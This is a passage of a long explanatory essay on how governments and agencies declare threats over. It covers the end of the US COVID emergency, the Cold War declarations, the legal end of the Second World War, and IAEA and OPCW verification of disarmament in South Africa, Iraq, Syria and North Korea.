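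Much of this turned out milder than Hodge expected, at least in law. Congress had already separated the insurance guarantee from the emergency, so ending the emergency did not really cause the losses he described. Becerra's finding of a "credible risk" allowed the liability protection to continue without a current emergency, and the FDA's authorisations for drugs and tests remained in force for another three years. The Title 42 case ended quietly. Hodge was right that the larger dispute would continue, since the administration had already proposed new asylum restrictions in January to replace the expulsions. His description fits Medicaid best, although the turbulence there was mostly administrative, as states had to check whether tens of millions of people still qualified.

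Hodge also thought that Biden's remark in September was inappropriate, and he reported that epidemiologists were worried that the pandemic was not winding down enough. He warned that another 180,000 Americans would die that year if the death rate of early 2023 continued. That projection extended a winter rate over twelve months. At the late-March rate, the annual total would have been about 84,000. COVID-19 was the fourth leading cause of death in the United States in 2022, according to CBS News' *COVID global health emergency is officially ending, WHO says*.

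Hodge believed that vaccination and modest precautions would have prevented most of these deaths, but vaccines remained free for most people after 11 May. Keeping the emergency would have preserved payments to hospitals and free tests, though it's unclear how many lives these would have saved. The critics probably have a better argument in the loss of laboratory data, because the government gave up a power that cost it relatively little to keep.

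Other critics thought the emergency had lasted too long because it was useful to the government. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, who championed the resolution, wrote after Biden signed it that the president could no longer "use the pandemic as an excuse" to push through his policies. Politico Pro reports that Congress appropriated $4.6 trillion to fight the virus in 2020 and 2021, and that hundreds of regulations came to depend on the public health emergency. The spending total is weak evidence of a motive for renewing the emergency, because Congress had approved the money in separate laws. The Migration Policy Institute also notes that stimulus payments and extra unemployment benefits had already ended or did not depend on the emergency declarations.

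Student debt is a better example for these critics. The Congressional Research Service lists the pause on student loan payments and a proposed one-time cancellation of debt among the measures that relied on the national emergency. The administration announced the cancellation plan in August 2022, less than a month before Biden said that the pandemic was over. The plan gave the administration a reason to keep the national emergency in force, but doesn't prove that it did so for that reason. The administration had also been trying since the spring to give up a different power, to expel migrants. Its opponents were no more consistent. The House's bill to end the public health emergency at once would probably have ended the expulsions too, while Republican-led states were asking the Supreme Court to keep them.

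## How governments declared the Cold War over

The Cold War, the confrontation between the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies, began in the late 1940s. The leaders of the two sides declared it over several times between 1989 and 1992. No law or treaty specified who could end it, whereas American law names the people who can end a public health emergency. It also had no expert committee and no agreed criterion for deciding when it was over.

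President George H. W. Bush came closest to setting a criterion for the end of the Cold War. In May 1989, at Mainz in West Germany, he said the Cold War had begun with the division of Europe and could end only when Europe was whole. The Soviet government had not agreed to this test, but it fits Bush's later actions. He refused to declare the Cold War over that December, when Germany was still divided, and signed a declaration in November 1990, after Germany had united.

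George H. W. Bush's administration was wary of announcing the end too soon. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, was troubled by how willing Ronald Reagan's team had been to declare the Cold War over, according to The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989*. Reagan left office in January 1989, so the debate over whether such declarations were premature began before the Berlin Wall fell.

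### Malta, December 1989

Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, on ships off Malta less than a month after East Germany opened the Wall. They signed no agreements. Bush had wanted an informal meeting without a set agenda, and told reporters he had not come to negotiate the details of arms control.

At Gorbachev's joint press conference with Bush, a journalist asked him whether the Cold War was over. He replied that both leaders had stated that the world "leaves one epoch of cold war and enters another epoch", according to the transcript in World History Commons' *Joint Press Conference of President Bush and Chairman Gorbachev* (1989). He called this the very beginning of a long road and said that the arms race, mistrust and ideological struggle should become things of the past. He also said he had assured Bush that the Soviet Union would never start a "hot war" against the United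 States.

The next day, at NATO's headquarters in Brussels, a reporter asked Bush whether he agreed. "I'm not going to answer it," he said, according to the transcript from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1989). He accepted that the Cold War was no longer raging as it had during the Berlin blockade, but said that if he signalled there was no Cold War, people would ask what American troops were doing in Europe. He also thought it "premature" to speak of a peace dividend, meaning money moved from defence to other uses, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will Keep Some Troops in Europe, Bush Pledges*.

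Bush was therefore worried more about the consequences of the statement than about whether it was true. A declaration could have removed the public justification for keeping troops abroad and for a large defence budget, though it could not have cancelled any legal power, because no statute depended on the Cold War.

Only Gorbachev came close to declaring the Cold War over at Malta, and Bush declined to confirm it a day later, though popular accounts often say that the two men declared it jointly. *Soviet Transcript of the Malta Summit, December 2-3, 1989*, in *Masterpieces of History*, more carefully describes the summit as "symbolically closing the Cold War".

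### London and Paris, 1990

In London in July 1990, NATO's leaders issued a declaration that referred to the eastern countries in the past tense, as having been "our adversaries in the Cold War". The leaders did not declare the confrontation over, but proposed that NATO and the Warsaw Pact jointly state that they were no longer adversaries. This was sensible, since one side can't settle whether the other is still hostile.

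NATO governments also took precautions in case a threat returned. The alliance would have smaller forces at lower readiness, but would rely more on its ability to build up larger ones. It would keep nuclear weapons in Europe for the foreseeable future as "weapons of last resort".

On 19 November 1990, the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed a joint statement declaring that "they are no longer adversaries". They also affirmed the end of more than four decades of division (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They promised to keep only the forces they needed to prevent war and defend themselves, and never to use their weapons except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the United Nations Charter.

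Two days later, a larger group, all 34 states in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), signed the Charter of Paris. The CSCE included neutral countries as well as members of both alliances. The American Presidency Project's *Text of the Charter of Paris for a New Europe* (1990) reads, "The era of confrontation and division of Europe has ended." Neither document contains the words "Cold War", but the OSCE, the CSCE's successor, says the Paris leaders "declared the end of the Cold War", and most people have read the Charter that way.

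The two texts were political promises, not treaties, and no court could enforce them. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires states to register their treaties with the UN, and the signatories specified that neither text was eligible for registration. Some of the promises repeated legal duties that states already had, notably the duty not to threaten or use force against another state's territory.

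The 22 states also signed a binding agreement that week, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. The treaty did not declare the confrontation over; the states did so in a separate document that had no legal force.

The Charter of Paris also started more than it ended. Its signatories set up a secretariat in Prague, a conflict prevention centre in Vienna and an office for free elections in Warsaw, and they agreed that their foreign ministers would meet at least once a year. In *The Charter of Paris and the OSCE today*, Hill (2020) calls the contents "both an ending and a beginning". Perrin de Brichambaut (2026) takes much the same view in *The Charter of Paris in Perspective*, though as a former Secretary General of the OSCE he has some reason to emphasise the beginning.

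### Victory and friendship, 1992

In June 1991, NATO's foreign ministers declared, "We have seen the end of East-West antagonism" (NATO, 1991). The Soviet Union dissolved six months later. Russia inherited its nuclear command and UN seat, but the government that had signed the Paris documents no longer existed. Western leaders soon made new declarations with Russia.

Bush spoke first, and alone. "By the grace of God, America won the cold war," he told Congress on 28 January 1992. He added that it "didn't end; it was won". This was the only one of the declarations that named a winner. It was also the one most closely tied to particular weapons and budgets. As Bush (1992), in *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, set out, the United States would:

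- stop building B-2 bombers after the 20 it had begun to buy
- cancel a small intercontinental missile
- stop making new warheads for its submarine missiles
- stop producing the large Peacekeeper missile
- buy no more advanced cruise missiles.

American bombers had already come off round-the-clock alert. Bush expected the new reductions to save $50 billion over five years, a modest peace dividend, though in Brussels he had rejected talk of one. He offered deeper nuclear cuts if the former Soviet states gave up their land-based missiles with multiple warheads. But he said the reductions would go "this deep, and no deeper", and asked Congress to pay for a defence against small missile attacks.

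Two days later John Major, the British prime minister, issued a joint declaration with Russia that the two countries "have left behind the period of the Cold War" (John Major Archive, *Mr Major's Joint Declaration with the Russian Federation*, 1992). On 1 February, Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, met at Camp David, near Washington, and declared that their countries "do not regard each other as potential adversaries" (Los Angeles Times, *Text of the Declaration on U.S.-Russia Relations*). They promised to remove "any remnants of Cold War hostility", partly by reducing their long-range nuclear arsenals, but gave no numbers or dates.

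In 1990 the 22 states had said that they were not adversaries at that moment. By adding the word "potential", Bush and Yeltsin said that neither saw the other as a possible future enemy. That claim was much harder to support about Russia, a five-week-old state with thousands of warheads and a collapsing economy.

The claim of victory also fits badly with the declaration of friendship four days later. Gorbachev maintained for years that ending the Cold War was a shared achievement. The smallpox certificate had carried weight partly because both Americans and Soviets signed it. The two sides also signed a declaration that the Cold War was over, but American leaders described the outcome to their own public as the other side's defeat.

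### Intentions and warheads

All these declarations were about intentions. The weapons that had made the Cold War a danger to the whole world were still there.

| Warheads in military stockpiles | 1990 | 1992 | Start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21,400 | 13,700 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 33,000 | 25,000 | 4,300 |
| Both | 54,400 | 38,700 | 8,000 |

These numbers are rounded and exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The American figures for 1990 and 1992 come from the government's published history. The others are estimates associated with the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, and the Soviet ones are much less certain. Some older estimates put the 1990 Soviet stockpile at about 37,000.

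Much of the fall in American warheads between 1990 and 1992 came from short-range weapons that Bush withdrew in September 1991 without a treaty. Gorbachev responded with similar cuts a week later. By then, the two governments trusted each other enough to give up at least some weapons on each other's word. But when Bush and Yeltsin declared their friendship, their countries still had nearly five times as many warheads as in 2025, when relations were openly hostile.

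Governments were right, up to a point, to consider intentions when they drafted the declarations in 1990. Warheads alone don't make a threat. Americans don't fear the British and French arsenals, because they have no reason to think that Britain or France would attack them.

There was also good evidence that Soviet intentions had changed. Gorbachev had let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops, and he later accepted a united Germany inside NATO. In Brussels, Bush cited Gorbachev's handling of Eastern Europe as a reason for his own "new thinking". He added that Gorbachev was willing to support a treaty on conventional forces that would require larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the West. A government that was only pretending to have changed would have been unlikely to make such large concessions.

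Some Soviet actions suggested that the Cold War was not over. Before the Soviet Union signed the treaty on conventional forces, its army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area the treaty covered. In January 1991, less than two months after the Paris summit, Soviet troops killed 14 civilians in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, which was trying to leave the Soviet Union.

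Intentions can change much faster than arsenals. In January 1994, Presidents Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check that the other had done so, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. A declaration of friendship also does little to prevent accidents. In January 1995, three years after the two countries had stopped calling each other potential adversaries, Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked as if it might be an American missile, and the alarm reached Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

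### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known assessment from outside government came from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project. Since 1947 it has published the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents global catastrophe. In late 1991 the *Bulletin* moved the Clock from 10 to 17 minutes before midnight, the furthest it has ever been. It cited START, the new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the cuts both sides had made without a treaty. In January 2026 it set the Clock at 85 seconds before midnight, the closest ever.

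Nobody appointed the *Bulletin*, and no government's powers depend on the Clock. The *Bulletin*'s experts do not calculate the setting from a formula, so a reader can't work out what would have justified 20 minutes instead of 17. The two settings also reflect somewhat different threats, because the *Bulletin* now considers climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence as well as nuclear war. The 85-second setting is therefore not a judgement on Russia and the United States alone.

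Still, the Clock can show degrees of danger, unlike the official declarations. Governments could either declare the Cold War over or not, much as WHO can either declare an emergency or not. In 1991 the *Bulletin* could report a large improvement without claiming that the danger had gone, so it had nothing to withdraw when it moved the hand forward again in 1995, to 14 minutes to midnight.

### How the Second World War ended in American law

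The Cold War had no legal end because it had never been a war in law. The Second World War shows what happens when many legal powers do depend on a war. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan that September, but in American law the war ended in stages over nearly seven years:

1. On 31 December 1946 President Harry Truman proclaimed that hostilities had ended. Some wartime powers lapsed, but he specified that "a state of war still exists".
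2. In July 1947 Congress repealed or set end dates for many other wartime laws.
3. In September 1947 peace treaties with Italy and three of Germany's smaller allies took effect.
4. In October 1951 Congress and Truman ended the state of war with Germany, by a joint resolution and a proclamation.
5. On 28 April 1952 the peace treaty with Japan took effect, and Truman ended the national emergencies that his predecessor had declared in 1939 and 1941.

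Germany had no peace treaty in 1951 because the Cold War had divided the country. The treaty that settled its status was signed in September 1990. The leaders in Paris welcomed the treaty in the same Charter in which they declared the division of Europe over.

Kurt Ludecke, a German former member of the Nazi party, challenged the delay. He had fallen out with other members, escaped from a concentration camp and then, in the United States, written a book called *I Knew Hitler*. The American authorities arrested him the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In January 1946, eight months after Germany's surrender, the Attorney General ordered his removal under the Alien Enemy Act of 1798, which applies when there is a "declared war". Ludecke argued that the power to remove him had ended with the fighting. Another 530 people were awaiting the result of his case.

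The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Ludecke in *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), by five votes to four. "War does not cease with a cease-fire order," Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority. A treaty, a statute or a presidential proclamation can end a state of war, but in each case "its termination is a political act". Frankfurter held that judges had neither the competence nor the responsibility to decide whether a German in America was still dangerous after the fighting stopped. He added that a government can hardly deport enemy citizens during the fighting, so the power to deport them would be almost useless if it ended at the ceasefire.

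Frankfurter left open whether a court could ever find that a war had ended while the government still officially treated it as ongoing. The four dissenters thought this was such a case. Justice Hugo Black called it a fiction that the country was still at war with Germany in the sense the Act required. According to the Free Speech Center, dissenters feared for due process and free speech.

The majority's argument about who should decide when a war ends is persuasive, but officials who benefit from a wartime power may be tempted to delay that decision. An appeals court still followed *Ludecke* in 1949, in *United States ex rel. Bejeuhr v. Shaughnessy*. It held that the war with Germany was "not yet terminated", more than four years after the surrender, and that the Attorney General could keep deporting enemy citizens.

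Yet judges did not always accept the official date. In *Lee v. Madigan* (1959), the Supreme Court considered a soldier whom a military court had convicted of conspiracy to murder in California in June 1949. The law barred military trials for such crimes "in time of peace". The Court held that June 1949 had been a time of peace for that purpose, although the formal state of war continued. The year 1949 therefore counted as wartime for a German whom the government wanted to deport but as peacetime for a soldier accused of a capital crime. This difference is probably sensible, since the two laws protect against different things and wartime need not end on the same day for both.

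*Ludecke* became important again when President Donald Trump used the 1798 Act in 2025 to deport people he accused of belonging to a Venezuelan gang. A panel of the Fifth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, stressed that *Ludecke* still allowed judges to interpret the statute. The full court later set that opinion aside, and in August 2026 it dismissed the appeal as moot, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. The courts have therefore not settled how far judges may question a president's claim that the Act applies.

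### Rival dates

Historians have had to choose an end date for the Cold War because, unlike the US war with Japan, it has no end date in law. Their choices differ by about three years.

Jack Matlock, Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, dates the ideological end of the Cold War to December 1988, when Gorbachev, in a speech to the United Nations, renounced class struggle as a basis for foreign policy. According to *The United States at the End of the Cold War, 1989–1993*, an article in an Oxford reference work, the Cold War "may have ended" on 9 November 1989, when the Berlin Wall opened, and was "certainly" over by Bush's address on 28 January 1992. World History Commons notes that some participants and historians prefer the Malta summit of December 1989. Others choose German unification in October 1990, the Paris summit that November or the dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991.

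Most of the disagreement is about what the Cold War was. If it was a contest of ideologies, it could end with a speech. If it was the division of Europe, which was roughly Bush's test at Mainz, it ended in 1989 or 1990. If it was a rivalry between two superpowers, it lasted as long as both existed. According to the same Oxford article, polls in January 1991 found for the first time that a majority of Americans thought the Cold War was over. By then Bush had signed two documents to that effect.

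All these dates also come from Europe, Washington or Moscow. China signed none of the declarations, and Korea was still divided, with no peace treaty to replace the armistice of 1953.

### Right at the time, or premature?

NATO repeated the declaration for two decades. In 1997, NATO and Russia agreed that they "do not consider each other as adversaries". In 2010, NATO leaders wrote that the Euro-Atlantic area was at peace and that they wanted a strategic partnership with Russia. Four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, NATO leaders called Russia "the most significant and direct threat" to their security.

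Some analysts think the optimism failed much earlier. The OSCE Network of Think Tanks judges that the hopes in the Charter of Paris "did not last long", and points to the collapse of the Soviet Union, the wars in the Balkans and the unresolved conflicts in former Soviet republics. On this view, the leaders in Paris announced a new order before they had built one. The Charter's signatories renewed their promises not to change borders by force but gave no one the means to enforce them. Russia broke those promises by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading Ukraine.

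The opposing argument is that the declarations accurately described the situation in 1990. The Warsaw Pact dissolved itself in July 1991, Soviet and then Russian troops had left Germany by 1994, and no Soviet attack on Western Europe was imminent. A later conflict with a different government over different territory does not show that the Cold War had continued, just as WHO's second mpox emergency did not mean the first had been ended too early.

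Separating the factual claims from the promises resolves much of the dispute. The leaders in Paris wrote that an era "has ended", which was about right. Their next sentence, that "henceforth" their relations would rest on respect and co-operation, was a promise and a forecast, and it failed. The Camp David declaration is harder to defend, because its claim that the two countries were not even potential adversaries was partly about the future, and their arsenals gave both governments a reason to be cautious. Bush seems to have felt this, since he had told Congress four days earlier that the world was still dangerous.

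The New START treaty often comes up in arguments about whether the Cold War is over. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did too, but the two governments had no formal agreement to do so when the treaty expired in February 2026. For the first time in more than thirty years, no treaty in force capped their long-range arsenals.

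The expiry of New START in 2026 was weaker evidence that the Cold War had returned than many people thought, because no treaty capped the two countries' strategic nuclear arsenals when Bush and Yeltsin met in 1992. Bush and Gorbachev had signed START in July 1991, but it took effect only in December 1994. In 1992, however, both governments were cutting their arsenals and expected to cut further, whereas by 2026 both were modernising them and neither could any longer send inspectors to count what the other had deployed.

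## What weapons inspectors can and cannot certify

Inspectors can check whether a government's weapons declaration is accurate by visiting the listed sites, counting the weapons there and comparing the count with the declaration. Establishing that the declaration is complete, meaning that the government has declared every weapon it has, is harder. For example, inspectors could confirm that a declaration of six bombs is accurate even though the country has eight.

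Two bodies make most of these findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies that states destroy their chemical weapons. Neither is responsible for declaring a threat over, but governments have made sanctions depend on inspectors' findings, and in Iraq a dispute over those findings preceded a war.

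### Checking the books

Nuclear inspectors work partly as auditors. For each plant they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

$$\text{MUF} = (B + P - S) - E$$

Here $B$ is the stock at the start of the period, $P$ is what the plant received or produced, $S$ is what it sent away, and $E$ is what inspectors find at the end. If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is perfect, the result is zero.

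Measurement errors limit how accurately inspectors can account for nuclear material. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 8 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm one time in twenty, they will investigate when about 13 kg seems to be missing. A thief would have to take about 26 kg to have a 95% chance of triggering that alarm. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for a first bomb, so the accounts alone could miss the theft of enough plutonium for two or three. Inspectors use cameras and seals largely to detect thefts that the accounts would miss.

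The equation also covers only declared plants. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing seriously wrong. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Some of the work had taken place at the same site as the facilities they had inspected. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), the IAEA determined in 2003 that Iran had deceived it for twenty years through a deliberate "policy of concealment".

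### The broader conclusion

The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. States that accept this voluntary agreement must describe their whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other places at short notice, usually 24 hours. They take swabs, which can pick up particles of enriched uranium years after enrichment stopped. They also compare what a state has told them with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers.

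Every year the IAEA's staff evaluate each state as a whole. For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement (the basic inspection treaty) and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* sets out three findings that they need:

- no indication that the state has diverted declared material from peaceful use
- no indication of undeclared production or processing at declared facilities
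- no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state.

They must also have dealt with any anomalies and inconsistencies. The IAEA can then draw its "broader conclusion" that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". If it is still working on the third finding, it draws this conclusion only for "declared nuclear material".

The Egyptian news site El Balad reports the results for 2025:

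| State's agreements | Conclusion for 2025 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 32 |
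| Comprehensive agreement with an old exemption for states with little nuclear material | None | 11 |

The table leaves out Iran, which the IAEA assessed separately, and the states whose agreements cover only some of their facilities. The total of 75 matched that of 2024, when the IAEA first drew the conclusion for Morocco.

The IAEA's broader conclusion is weaker than its wording suggests. It relies on finding "no indication" of a hidden programme, and as with smallpox, the value of that finding depends on how likely surveillance would be to detect one if it existed. The IAEA publishes no estimate of that likelihood. The method is usable because a bomb programme is a large undertaking that needs uranium, specialised equipment and trained people, which gives inspectors many ways to detect it. A smaller or more easily disguised activity would be much harder to rule out.

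The conclusion also covers none of the countries that have nuclear weapons. For the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, the IAEA reports only on material at selected facilities. A clean finding for 75 states is therefore little guide to the danger of nuclear war.

Unlike most end declarations, the IAEA's broader conclusion has to be renewed each year. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* notes that Japan has received it every year since 2004. If inspectors lose access, they can decline to repeat the conclusion without having to say that last year's was wrong.

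The Security Council once used the broader conclusion as a criterion for ending restrictions. In Resolution 2231, adopted in 2015 to support a nuclear deal with Iran, it asked the IAEA to report "as soon as" it reached the conclusion for Iran (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Some restrictions would end with that report or after eight years, whichever came first. The IAEA never reached the conclusion, so UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme lapsed at the eight-year limit in October 2023.

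### South Africa opens its records

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in 1990. Technicians melted down the enriched uranium and returned it to the state's nuclear energy corporation. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the inventory was complete.

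The inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium a pilot plant could have made over more than a decade. They went through its daily operating records, interviewed the people who had run it and compared their estimate with the stock. The figures did not balance exactly, but they judged the declared amount consistent with what the plant could have produced. In 1992 they reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

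When inspectors made their 1992 finding, the South African government had not told them about the bombs. De Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament only in March 1993. The finding was still correct, because it concerned the uranium's location and not its past use in bombs. WHO's certification that China was free of smallpox was likewise correct despite an inaccurate history of the disease there.

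After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA brought in specialists from nuclear-armed states. South Africa had offered inspectors access to almost any place at any time. They visited former weapons buildings, examined what remained of the bomb components and watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari with concrete. Officials had shredded most of the design documents before the inspectors came, so the inspectors had to rely on staff members' memories for some of the programme's history. In September 1993 the IAEA reported no indication that any sensitive parts of the programme remained in usable form.

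Most governments accepted the inspectors' findings on South Africa. The country had already decided to give up its bombs and wanted to end its isolation, so its officials had an interest in the inspectors succeeding. Even so, the IAEA took until about 2010 to draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities.

Inspectors can find that a declaration is incomplete without being able to tell how much is missing. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's samples showed that it had done so several times, so the inspectors knew the declaration was false, but they couldn't tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. When they asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

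### Why Iraq could never pass

Security Council Resolution 687, of April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and let international inspectors destroy or remove them. It also had to give up any material it could use for a nuclear weapon. The Council would lift its ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had "completed all actions" required by these disarmament terms.

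The inspectors destroyed tens of thousands of chemical munitions. But Iraq had hidden part of its arsenal, and in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of that hidden stock and kept poor records. It also denied having made biological weapons until 1995. By then inspectors had evidence of the programme, and that year Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen weapons production, fled to Jordan.

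Because Iraq had lied, its true claim that the weapons no longer existed was almost impossible to prove. Inspectors could dig up fragments at a disposal site, but they couldn't reliably count weapons from corroded fragments. Any difference between what Iraq had once made and what inspectors could show it had used or destroyed remained "unaccounted for". More searching would not necessarily reduce that figure, because the evidence needed was gone. An honest government could have had the same difficulty if its predecessor had destroyed the weapons this way.

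Iraq also had less reason to cooperate than Resolution 687 implied, because American officials said several times in the 1990s that sanctions should stay even if Iraq disarmed. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and did not return for four years.

UN inspectors under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, had excellent access in Iraq. Between November 2002 and March 2003 they carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites and found some prohibited missiles and a few empty chemical warheads. In February, Blix told the Security Council that an Iraqi document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but said he could not rule out the possibility. On 7 March he said the remaining work would take months. The same day Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of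 the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. Their governments had treated the gaps in the accounts as evidence of hidden weapons. Missing records do make a hidden stockpile more likely, but how much more depends on the chance that the records would be missing even without one. That chance was very high in a country that had secretly destroyed weapons twelve years earlier.

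After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand staff, to look for banned weapons. It could search anywhere and question captured officials. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had no stockpiles at the time of the invasion. It also found that Saddam had wanted to keep the ability to make such weapons again, and had left his enemies unsure whether he had them, partly because he feared Iran.

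Even the army occupying Iraq could not fully count the country's chemical weapons. Over the next several years, American troops came across about 5,000 old chemical munitions, many of them corroded. These dated from before 1991 and were not evidence of the active programme that the invading governments had described, but they injured some of the soldiers.

On 29 June 2007 the Security Council ended the inspectors' mandate, with 14 votes in favour and Russia abstaining. It relied on assurances from the United States and Britain about the steps they had taken and on commitments by Iraq's new government. It did not find that Iraq had completed everything Resolution 687 required, which was the unusually demanding criterion originally set for ending the inspection regime. Russia complained that the decision gave no clear answer about the weapons.

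### Syria's declared chemicals

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people (more than 1,400 by some counts). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

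In July 2014 John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said that the deal had got 100 per cent of Syria's chemical weapons out, but that figure covered only the weapons Syria had declared. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and an investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. By January 2026 a separate OPCW team had issued five reports identifying those responsible for seven chemical attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). The team held the government responsible in most cases, but it also found that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard.

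After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors into places they had never reached. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in the north and centre of the country. UN Geneva (2026) reports that they included rockets of the type used at Ghouta, the attack that led other governments to demand that Assad disarm. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* adds that some of the bombs matched those used in 2017 attacks on two towns, including Khan Shaykhun.

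The Syrian government's cooperation has not made it easy to count the country's chemical weapons. Inspectors visited more than 20 of the suspected locations between March 2025 and May 2026, with a break when security worsened. At that rate, visiting the rest would take over four years. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the government had told the OPCW about the site. Of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 were still open, and the OPCW said the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

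Syria corrected the declaration in June 2026. It added a production facility, two storage facilities and hidden munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, according to Defence24. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in early November a team of inspectors identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

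In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights until it had completed a list of measures, which included declaring all its chemical weapons and resolving every open question. In November 2025 they relaxed this condition, letting the OPCW's executive council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". The council did so in July 2026, less than two months after the OPCW had reported that Syria had completed none of the measures. According to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), the decision rewarded "constructive engagement". It was probably sensible, since the government that had lied was gone and its successor was helping, but it is not evidence that Syria's chemical weapons are gone.

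### What "declared" meant in 2023

On 7 July 2023 the OPCW announced that its member states had destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared. The United States destroyed the last weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, at an army depot in Kentucky. Eight states had declared more than 72,000 tonnes of agent in total, and inspectors had verified its destruction over 26 years. The announcement covered only declared stockpiles, so it did not establish that chemical weapons no longer existed.

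The word "declared" excluded stockpiles held by countries outside the Convention and any that members had hidden. South Korea's government believes that North Korea, which is outside the Convention, has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

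The July 2023 announcement covered only declared chemical weapons. The bombs that inspectors found in Syria in 2026 almost certainly existed at the time, but they did not count against the announcement because nobody had declared them. Once Syria did, the world again had declared chemical weapons awaiting destruction, so a more honest declaration made the official position look worse.

### North Korea and a verdict by tweet

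On 12 June 2018 President Trump met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore. The next day Trump wrote on Twitter, "There is no longer a Nuclear Threat from North Korea." Kim had promised to "work toward" removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula, but he had not listed his weapons, given any up or admitted an inspector. IAEA inspectors had been out of the country since 2009.

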